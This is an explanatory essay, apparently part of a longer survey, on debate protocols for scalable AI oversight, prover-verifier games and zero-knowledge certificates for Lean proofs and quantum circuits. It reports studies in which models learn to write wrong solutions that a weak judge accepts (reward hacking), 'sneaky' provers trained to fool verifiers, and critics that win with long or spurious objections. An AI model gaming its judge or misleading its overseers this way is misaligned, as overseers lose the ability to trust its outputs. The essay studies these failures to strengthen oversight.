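Every task in Merlin-Bench comes with a sound protocol written for it, but ordinary mathematical prose has none. *Debate* replaces the verifier's random questions with an opponent. One model defends a long argument, another attacks it, and a judge who may be much weaker than both examines only the step on which they finally disagree. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the idea in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

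### Finding one bad step among a million

Suppose a calculation starts at 1 and doubles the number eight times, keeping only the remainder on division by 91. The correct values are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 37 and 74. The prover falsely claims that the result is 75. A critic has done the same calculation, and the debate goes as follows:

1. The prover must state the value after four steps. It says 90, because doubling 90 four times really does give 75. The critic replies that the error is in the first half.
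2. The prover states the value after two steps as 4, which is correct. The critic points to the two steps from 4 to 90.
3. The prover states the value after three steps as 45, because doubling 45 gives 90. The critic points to the step from 4 to 45.
4. The judge doubles 4, gets 8 and rejects the claim.

The prover can move the error but can't remove it, because correct steps starting from 1 lead to 74. Each round halves the disputed stretch. For a computation of 1,000,000 steps, 20 rounds leave one step, since 2^20 is 1,048,576. The judge reads 20 intermediate results and checks that one step. By contrast, the verifier in the first section, who read 1,000 random lines of a million-line proof, missed the one false line 99.9% of the time.

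The improvement comes entirely from the critic. A dishonest critic can't defeat a correct argument, because every step it could point to will pass the judge's check. But if a claim is false and the critic overlooks the error or cooperates with the prover, the judge will accept the claim. The soundness of an interactive proof depends only on the verifier, whereas debate also requires a capable critic that is trying to win.

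### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2018 proposal assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater does little more work than the original computation requires, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power.

In their setting, the computation can put questions to an *oracle*, which stands for human judgement. For a proof, a question might be "does this line follow from the two before it?" The oracle is a black box, so nobody has a formula for its answers. This rules out the most powerful tools of the last section, because the theorem that IP equals PSPACE and the PCP theorem both fail for computations that consult a black box. (*How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends interactive proofs with one prover to some computations of this kind.)

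For a computation with T steps that uses S bits of memory, the halving protocol needs the following work, up to constant factors:

| Party | Task | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prover | Runs the computation and reports the midpoints | T log T |
| Honest critic | Runs the computation and picks the wrong half | T log T |
| Judge | Reads the midpoints and checks one step | S log T, with a fixed number of questions to the oracle |

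In a second protocol, the prover writes out every step, the critic names one as wrong, and the judge reads only that step and the entries it depends on. A journal editor could similarly check a referee's claim that line 412 doesn't follow from line 398 by reading only those lines. If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest side wins every time in both protocols. To defend an existence claim, the prover can first supply a witness and then argue step by step that it works.

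People don't always agree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider an oracle whose answers are random. At each step, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes. The two debaters then jointly draw a random number that decides the answer, so neither controls it. If the critic thinks a stated probability is wrong, it stops the debate, and the judge puts that one question to many people and compares their answers with the stated probability. A true claim passes with probability at least 3/5 and a false one with probability at most 2/5, and repeating the debate widens the gap.

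The theorem requires the computation not to be too sensitive to the oracle. If the probability of each oracle answer changes by at most δ, the probability of the final result must change by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements needed grows with K². It doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but with the paper's constants, settling one dispute takes about 20 million judgements even when K is 1. Better constants are probably possible, and a Lean proof of the theorem uses different ones.

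The random version also works poorly for proofs. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, all of which must be right, and a different random reader checks each one. If each reader accepts with probability 99.99%, all of them accept about 90% of the time. If that probability drops to 99.9%, all of them accept only 37% of the time. A change of 0.09 percentage points per step therefore changes the result by about 54 points, so K is at least about 600. The protocol saves judging effort only when K is well below the square root of the number of steps, about 32 here. The version with a consistent oracle is therefore the useful one for mathematics, and it requires steps so small that competent readers would always agree about them.

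In practice, debate also assumes that the debaters can predict human judgements accurately, that people judge the disputed step correctly, and that the prover can write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. The last assumption is a serious restriction because it means abandoning the original hope of settling arguments too long for anyone to write down.

### When the critic knows that a flaw exists but can't find it

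Suppose a prover claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two primes of about 300 digits each. The prover divides the possible factors, up to the square root, into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false. The critic can learn that much from the Miller–Rabin test, but to say which claim is false it would have to locate a factor, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for numbers this large. If the critic guesses, the prover divides the chosen interval into ten more, and so on, so the critic would need about 300 correct guesses in a row.

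This is the *obfuscated-arguments problem*. The critic has a certificate that the number is composite but no witness, which would be a factor. The prover doesn't need to know where the flaw is either, and only has to break the argument into pieces that are too hard for both sides.

In this example the judge could repeat the Miller–Rabin test and ignore the debate. But for many questions the critic's only evidence is another long argument for the opposite conclusion. The prover can then say that this argument must also contain a false step, though it can't say where. The honest and dishonest sides look much the same to the judge. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), such arguments arose naturally in experiments that Beth Barnes reported in 2020.

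Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because the prover has to write out every step, so an honest critic can check them all. A mathematical manuscript that writes out every step is safe for the same reason, but one that says "the remaining cases follow by standard arguments" is not, because that line may stand for a lemma that neither debater can prove or refute.

### Prover–estimator debate

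The 2025 protocol no longer asks the critic to find the flaw. Instead, an *estimator* says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, and the prover has to show where those estimates are wrong:

1. The prover answers the original question, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into a few subclaims.
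3. The estimator gives probabilities for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Together these imply a new probability for the claim itself.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains in proportion to the difference. If it differs in the other direction, the prover loses.
5. The prover chooses a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the estimates.

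In the example above, the estimator runs the Miller–Rabin test and gives "this number is prime" a probability close to zero. It then gives each of the ten subclaims a 90% chance of being true, since one of them is false and it can't tell which. If the prover can't tell either, it will probably pick a true one, and the estimate will be only ten points too low. In the next round, the estimator gives each part of that interval 99%, which is one point too low. The prover therefore earns almost nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't locate.

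An honest prover can do much better if it knows the answer to every subclaim, because it can always choose the one where the estimate is furthest from the truth. The rewards grow each round, so catching the estimator's error in a late round makes up for earlier losses.

But this works only if small errors in the estimates can't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Otherwise, a dishonest estimator could cast a lot of doubt on the claim by casting a little on every subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the decomposition to be *ρ-stable*. This means that, for every ε, if the answers to the subclaims are drawn at random in any way that makes each one wrong with probability at most ε, then the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε.

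Their main theorem covers debates with d levels of subclaims:

- An honest prover that knows all the answers and has a ρ-stable decomposition earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does.
- For every prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average earnings to that amount multiplied by the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error.

A prover that is right 60% of the time therefore earns little more than 60% of the payoff guaranteed to an honest prover. The second part holds without stability, so a prover can't gain by making a fragile argument. However, the protocol may also reject a fragile argument that is correct.

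The theorem concerns the average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right result on any one of them. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, and ten subclaims multiply it by about 10 billion. The proof uses the correct answers to construct the estimator, so it shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a practical way to train one. An early version of the paper had an error in the main theorem because it defined stability with conditional probabilities. Three of the paper's six contributors found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 revision uses the definition above.

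### Why most proofs are unstable

We can calculate ρ by asking how evenly errors could be spread over the subclaims and still overturn the conclusion.

| Conclusion and its support | Errors that overturn it | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Most studies show that a drug works, and two-thirds of them do | A quarter of the favourable studies | 4 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 of them do | Any one of the 50 | 50 |
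| A theorem follows from ten lemmas, all needed | Any one of the ten | 10 |
| A conjecture is false because of three separate counterexamples | All three | 1 |

The third row describes a normal proof. If exactly one of the ten lemmas is false, chosen at random, each has only a 10% chance of being false, but the proof certainly fails. If the prover halves a million-step proof 20 times, ρ is only 2 at each level but multiplies to about a million over the 20 levels. An honest prover's guaranteed earnings are then about one in two million, and telling honest and dishonest provers apart would take roughly a million debates, which is no better than checking a million steps.

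Mathematics does meet the condition when a result has independent support. Connes's conjecture is false if any one of the three published pairs of groups works, so the top level of that argument is as stable as possible. The proof for each pair, however, still depends on all its lemmas. The PCP encoding would also help. A correct proof passes every check, so half the checks would have to go wrong to mislead a judge who went by the majority. But the encoding needs a complete formal proof, which the Lean kernel could check directly.

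Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on each part. They suggest requiring Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and using debate for less precise ones. Whether a formal statement faithfully expresses the intended claim would be a natural question for debate, but the answer can also depend on each detail. A mistake in any one of the 22 definitions in OpenAI's file on Connes's conjecture could change what the theorem means.

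*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator with a simpler critic. The prover lists its subclaims and says which are true. The critic can win at once by showing that the argument is too sensitive, as with the 50 papers out of 99. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities it can calculate from the structure of the argument. If the claim is false, the critic has a probability of at least 1/ρ of picking a false subclaim, so over d levels it has a probability of at least 1/ρ^d of reaching a false statement that a person can judge. For the drug studies, with ρ = 4 and two levels, this probability is at least 1 in 16. The protocol works for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy for each side whatever the other does.

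Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats human judgement as a black box can do substantially better. Such a protocol always needs a number of queries proportional to ρ^d to find the flawed subclaim. For an ordinary proof, this is roughly the number of steps, so some party has to go through all of them. In doubly-efficient debate the critic does this, which spares the judge from reading a long proof.

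### Training models to write for a weak judge

A related method is the *prover–verifier game*, which Cem Anil and colleagues described in 2021. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues built on this work in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), training three kinds of model on mathematics problems. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct, a "helpful" prover learned to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover learned to write wrong ones that it accepts. As training went on, the verifier became harder to fool, and people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions but less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's. Skill at convincing a small model seems to carry over to convincing people, for wrong solutions as well as right ones.

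Training a model to be easy to check can make it worse at solving problems. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes using one model to solve the problem and a second, the translator, to turn the solution into a proof that the verifier can check. Half the time, the translator plays a sneaky role and argues for a wrong answer.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, ran the most relevant test of debate itself. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that stayed fixed during training and solved about 67% of the problems on its own. In the baseline, the judge read one solution and decided whether the final answer was correct. In the debate version, the model in training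 also wrote a critique of up to 150 words, which the judge read with the solution. The judge voted eight times. If six votes favoured the solution, its writer received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

| Training signal | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Program compares the final answer with the correct one | 77.3% |

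Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and an answer key. Its larger benefit appeared later in training. When the judge read only the solution, it became steadily worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones, because the model was learning to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. When the judge also read a critique, it stayed reliable for much longer. With a still weaker judge, the solution-only baseline failed sooner, but adding a round in which the writer answered the critique made up for the judge's weakness.

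Critics can exploit a judge too. Before Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not the solution was right. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver's accuracy rose but the critic learned to persuade the judge with spurious objections. In the theoretical protocols, a spurious objection loses because the judge checks the disputed step, but a model that reads a critique as a whole might not check anything.

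Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found direct evidence of this difference on coding and logic puzzles. They compared debate with a baseline in which the model that wrote an answer also defended it, with no critic. Debate improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to verify. In the other two pairs, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had spoken. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs.

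Human judges may gain more from debate than models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser who argued for one answer produced no improvement. The starting figure was low partly because the experiment balanced the numbers of people with true and false beliefs about the topic, and 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop could be due to chance.

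None of these experiments tested debate on research proofs. Even in their mathematical experiment, Kenton and colleagues counted a solution as correct if its final answer was right, so a critic got no credit for exposing a bad argument that reached the right answer. A closer test would use proofs with known errors, like those the First Proof referees found, and measure how often a judge who reads only the disputed step reaches the referees' verdict.

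## Lean theorems in zero knowledge: certifying a proof the checker never sees

In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the prover convinces the verifier that it has a valid object, such as a proof or a program, without revealing anything else about it. The verifier reads none of the argument, whereas a judge in a debate reads only the disputed step. Zero-knowledge proofs are useful when the object has to stay secret. For example, a company might want to show that its software is safe when the safety proof would reveal how the software works.

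### Showing that two graphs match without showing how

Suppose two large graphs are isomorphic, and the prover knows a renaming of the points that turns the first into the second. The prover can demonstrate this without revealing the renaming:

1. The prover renames the first graph's points at random and sends the result, H.
2. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two original graphs and asks how to turn it into H.
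3. The prover sends a renaming, and the verifier checks it.

A prover who knows the secret can answer either question. If the graphs are not isomorphic, H can match at most one of them, so the prover fails at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new H, a false claim has about a one in a million chance of passing.

The verifier learns nothing about the secret from this exchange because it could have produced the whole record alone. It could toss the coin first, randomly relabel the chosen graph's vertices and call the result H. That record would look exactly like one from a real exchange.

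The exchange also shows that the prover has the secret renaming or could work it out at once, not just that a renaming exists. A prover who can answer both questions about the same H can get the secret renaming by combining one answer with the reverse of the other. Cryptographers call such an exchange a *proof of knowledge*.

### A hash in place of the verifier

A record of this exchange convinces nobody else, for the same reason as in the earlier graph test. Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir showed how to replace the live verifier with a hash function, which turns any file into a random-looking string of bits that anyone can recompute. The prover prepares the graphs for all the rounds, hashes them together and uses the resulting bits as the coin tosses. Changing any graph changes the bits unpredictably, so the prover can't fit the graphs to the questions.

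But a dishonest prover can now retry in private. With 20 rounds, it would need about a million attempts to find a set of graphs whose hash selects only questions it can answer, which a computer can do quickly. With 128 rounds, it would need about 2^128 attempts, which is infeasible. Soundness therefore depends on the prover's limited computing power and on the hash function having no exploitable pattern. A proof with this weaker guarantee is called an *argument*.

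### How zkPi hides a Lean proof

Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh of Stanford University built zkPi, which produces such certificates for Lean theorems. Their 2024 paper won the US National Security Agency's annual prize for cybersecurity research, according to SoS-VO's *2025 Best Scientific Cybersecurity Paper Competition Winner*. In zkPi the theorem is public, but the proof term, which Lean's kernel would normally check, stays private.

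The system has to express the type-checker's work as equations between numbers modulo a large prime. As a simpler example, suppose a prover working modulo 1,009 wants to show that it knows two factors of 91. The equation a × b = 91 is not enough, because numbers wrap around at 1,009. A prover could "factor" the prime 89 the same way, since 2 × 549 = 1,098, which leaves remainder 89 when divided by 1,009.

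The equations must therefore keep a and b small. The prover writes each number with four binary digits, and for each digit x, the equation x × x = x forces x to be 0 or 1. Then a and b are at most 15 and their product is at most 225, so it can't wrap around. Neither factor can be 1, because the other would have to be 91, which is too large. The whole claim takes nine equations, one for the product and eight for the digits. Without those eight, the product could wrap around, and a solution would not prove that 91 has smaller factors.

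For a Lean theorem, the hidden numbers encode the proof term and a record of the inferences that the type-checker makes. The equations test whether each inference follows one of Lean's typing rules. One rule, for example, allows a function from proofs of A to proofs of B to be applied only to a proof of A. The prover does any searching beforehand, as it does when it adds hints to an LRAT file. The certificate then comes together in three steps:

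1. The prover *commits* to the hidden numbers. A commitment is like a sealed envelope, since it fixes the numbers without showing them.
2. The prover hashes the commitment to get random challenges. These test the numbers by the kind of algebraic check used in the sum-check protocol, so a false record would almost certainly fail.
3. The prover sends a short certificate that the sealed numbers pass. The verifier checks it against the public theorem without opening the envelope.

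The result is a *zk-SNARK* (zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge). "Succinct" means that the certificate is short and quick to check.

They report that zkPi handled 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library and 14.1% of those in Mathlib, within 4.5 minutes per theorem. It missed the others partly because it supports only a subset of Lean. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *microLean and macroLean* that it lacks quotient types, which treat related objects as equal. Mathlib uses quotient types to construct the real numbers, which probably puts much of analysis out of zkPi's reach.

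### Running an existing checker in secret

Wang and colleagues' system, macroLean, runs an existing Lean checker, nanoda, inside a *zero-knowledge virtual machine* (zkVM), a simulated processor that can certify its own execution of any program. The zkVM they use is SP1. This approach avoids writing equations for Lean's rules by hand, and in principle it covers all of Lean. The table gives their results for the theorem that n + m = m + n for natural numbers.

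| Method | Time to make the certificate | Time to check | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lean on its own | None needed | 2.6 milliseconds | 61 KB |
| macroLean without secrecy | 2 minutes | 135 milliseconds | 5.6 MB |
| macroLean in zero knowledge | 16 minutes | 276 milliseconds | 4 KB |

For a theorem this small, checking the certificate takes about a hundred times as long as checking the proof, so the main benefit is secrecy. The team also wrote a checker for a simplified language, µLean. With it, they made a certificate for the same theorem in 67 seconds but could not make one for the irrationality of √2.

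macroLean also reveals a little about the hidden proof, because along with the certificate it publishes a hash of the input file and the number of definitions and theorems in it. Anyone who guesses the exact file can confirm the guess by hashing it, and the count roughly shows how much material the proof uses. Neither seems likely to matter much for a long proof.

A general Lean checker isn't always necessary. In *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking*, Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues (2026) certify that a secret program meets a public specification. Their certificates use ranking functions, which measure a program's progress. For example, if a ranking function takes whole-number values, falls at every step and can't go below zero, the program must eventually stop.

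### Google's hidden quantum circuit

A large enough quantum computer could break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. On 31 March 2026, Babbush and Neven (2026) announced in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* that Google had designed two quantum circuits that would do this with about a twentieth of the hardware in earlier estimates. Google published the circuits' resource requirements and a zero-knowledge proof so that defenders could plan, but withheld the circuits to avoid giving attackers a guide.

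In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) report that one circuit for attacking elliptic curve cryptography needs at most 1,200 logical (error-corrected) qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, the operations that largely determine the running time. The certificate covers only one component, a hidden circuit that adds two points on the curve using at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates and 1,175 qubits. The attack repeats this component 28 times, and each repetition needs about 200,000 more gates for table lookups, so the total is about 81 million. The rest of the attack was already public.

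Adding two points is an ordinary calculation, so a normal computer can simulate the circuit on one input at a time. Google ran the simulation inside SP1. The program hashed the secret circuit to generate 9,024 pseudo-random inputs, compared the circuit's answers with the correct ones, and counted its gates and qubits. The circuit gave the right answer for every input.

This allows errors on up to 1% of all inputs. A circuit with a higher error rate would pass all 9,024 tests with probability at most about 2^-130. Babbush and colleagues consider 1% acceptable because errors at that rate would make the quantum attack fail at most 1% of the time.

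Because the prover can retry, this test can't support the much lower limit on the error rate, about 0.03% with 95% confidence, that an auditor could claim after personally drawing 9,024 inputs and finding no errors. A circuit that was wrong on 0.1% of inputs would pass with probability about one in 8,300. The prover could make thousands of versions, each with a few extra gates that cancel out, and publish one that passed. At an error rate of 1%, the prover would need about 2^130 versions.

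The final certificate relies on elliptic curves, so a quantum computer of the kind the paper describes could forge it. Babbush and colleagues acknowledge the irony and note that no such computer exists yet.

### Secrecy that lasted two months

Gidney, who co-wrote the paper, recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (2026) that on 1 June André Schrottenloher, a researcher at Inria in France, then published a construction needing similar resources and slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Schrottenloher had worked out the main ideas from the Google team's earlier papers, one of which explained how to multiply numbers with fewer qubits.

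Gidney now thinks the team should have published openly. Announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a hard problem has a solution can make it much easier to find. Criminals also learn whom to threaten. These risks are consistent with the mathematical guarantee, which covers only what the certificate reveals beyond the truth of the claim.

Gidney also reports that Keegan Ryan found bugs in Google's public proof code that let it accept invalid circuits. Google has fixed the bugs. According to Wang and colleagues, the security company Trail of Bits exploited such bugs to produce a valid certificate for an even better circuit that it did not have. Schrottenloher's open construction is therefore better evidence than the original certificate that circuits that use so few resources exist.

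### Errors that nobody can inspect

A bug in a Lean checker would be worse if the proof were hidden. Other people could open Ramana Kumar's "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture and trace it to a bug in the kernel. If he had published only a zero-knowledge certificate, they would have had a certified disproof and nothing to examine. In July, two months after the macroLean paper, Kumar also showed how to get a false proof past nanoda, so the version inside macroLean probably had the same bug.

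Hiding the proof also makes some routine checks harder. Someone without the proof file can't run `#print axioms` on it, so the program inside the zkVM has to enforce a list of permitted axioms. The public statement must also fix every definition the theorem uses, or a prover could hide a faulty one along with the proof.

Even when readers can see every definition, the formal statement may not be faithful to the intended claim. A zero-knowledge certificate doesn't help them check this. It also hides the proof, so they can't see whether it seems too easy, which would be useful evidence that the statement is wrong.

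### What a certificate would have settled about Yang–Mills

OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof two weeks before the public could see the Lean code. If OpenAI had published the formal statement and a zero-knowledge certificate alongside the announcement, outsiders would have had strong evidence that it possessed a formal proof of that statement, without relying on the company or its committee.

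The formal statement would have been more useful to physicists than the certificate. Peter Woit wrote *Secret Unified Physics Slop* while everything was still secret. He couldn't tell what OpenAI meant by "existence" and at first wondered whether the result covered only a small volume of space. Publishing the formal statement would have answered that and let physicists look for weaknesses in the theorem from the start.

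The certificate would not have shown whether the statement described Yang–Mills theory, whether the 1,147-page written proof was correct or whether it credited earlier work properly. When the committee wrote its stronger tests, OpenAI would have had to prove each one and issue a new certificate, because outsiders can't extend a proof they don't have.

It would also have shown a different kind of knowledge from Google's. Google's certificate is evidence that the company has the circuit itself. OpenAI's would have shown that it had a proof that some limit exists, even though OpenAI, like everyone else, would not have known what the limit was.

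A certificate also needs a finished formal proof. The announcement, which Woit quotes, dates the written proof for quantum chromodynamics to 18 September. It gives a completion date for the Lean version only for pure Yang–Mills theory, so there may have been no finished formal proof of the other claims to certify.

Zero knowledge would make sense here only if there were a good reason to hide the proof. Google was worried about theft, but a proof about quantum fields poses no comparable danger. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence called for the details to be released immediately, which would have taken less work than producing a certificate and been more informative.

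### The cost for a million lines

No published system seems to have certified anything close to the size of the million-line Yang–Mills code in zero knowledge, but macroLean's results allow a rough estimate of the time needed. For its three test theorems, producing a certificate without secrecy took 10,000 to 46,000 times as long as checking the proof in Lean. If Lean needed an hour to check a million-line proof, producing such a certificate would take one to five years on one computer at the same ratios.

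SP1 divides a long computation into pieces of about four million instructions and certifies each piece separately, so a thousand computers could at best finish in 10 to 46 hours. These figures could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because they are extrapolated from theorems that Lean checks in milliseconds.

The last stage, which provides the secrecy, would add little time. It took between 14 and 17 minutes for each of the three theorems, and Wang and colleagues say that the size of this stage doesn't depend on the proof. The certificate for a million-line proof should therefore still be about 4 KB and take about a third of a second to check. At that scale, a certificate would save the recipient a lot of work even if secrecy didn't matter.

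### Checking the proof systems in Lean

Since one bug can undermine every certificate, several groups are verifying zero-knowledge software in Lean. Nethermind's *Towards formal verification of the first RISC-V zkVM* (2025) describes early work on selected components of RISC Zero, another zkVM. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (2026), Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach translate production code into Lean and prove that it matches a mathematical specification. They worked on eight pieces of code from RISC Zero and Plonky3, a toolkit that SP1 also uses.

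One of those pieces carries out a step of FRI, a randomized test of whether a long list of values comes from a low-degree polynomial. Klaus and colleagues warn that a mistake there, or even in the multiplication of two numbers, would silently invalidate every certificate the zkVM produces. An AI prover called Aleph supplied two of the missing proofs about FRI. The kernel checked these proofs, so the engineers didn't have to trust Aleph, but they still had to choose the specifications themselves.

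Other projects verify the protocols rather than the code. The Lean library *ArkLib* contains formally verified arguments of knowledge, including sum-check and FRI. Succinct, the company behind SP1, has published Lean proofs of security theorems for a zero-knowledge system. The cryptographic assumptions are axioms in these proofs, so a reader can see exactly what the security depends on.

This work covers only parts of the software so far, and even a fully verified zkVM would certify whatever program it ran, including a faulty one. The bugs Ryan found seem to have been in Google's own code, so verifying Plonky3 would not have fixed them. A system like macroLean also needs a correct Lean checker. A sensible next step would be to run, inside a zkVM, one of the formally verified checkers used on the Riemann hypothesis proof.
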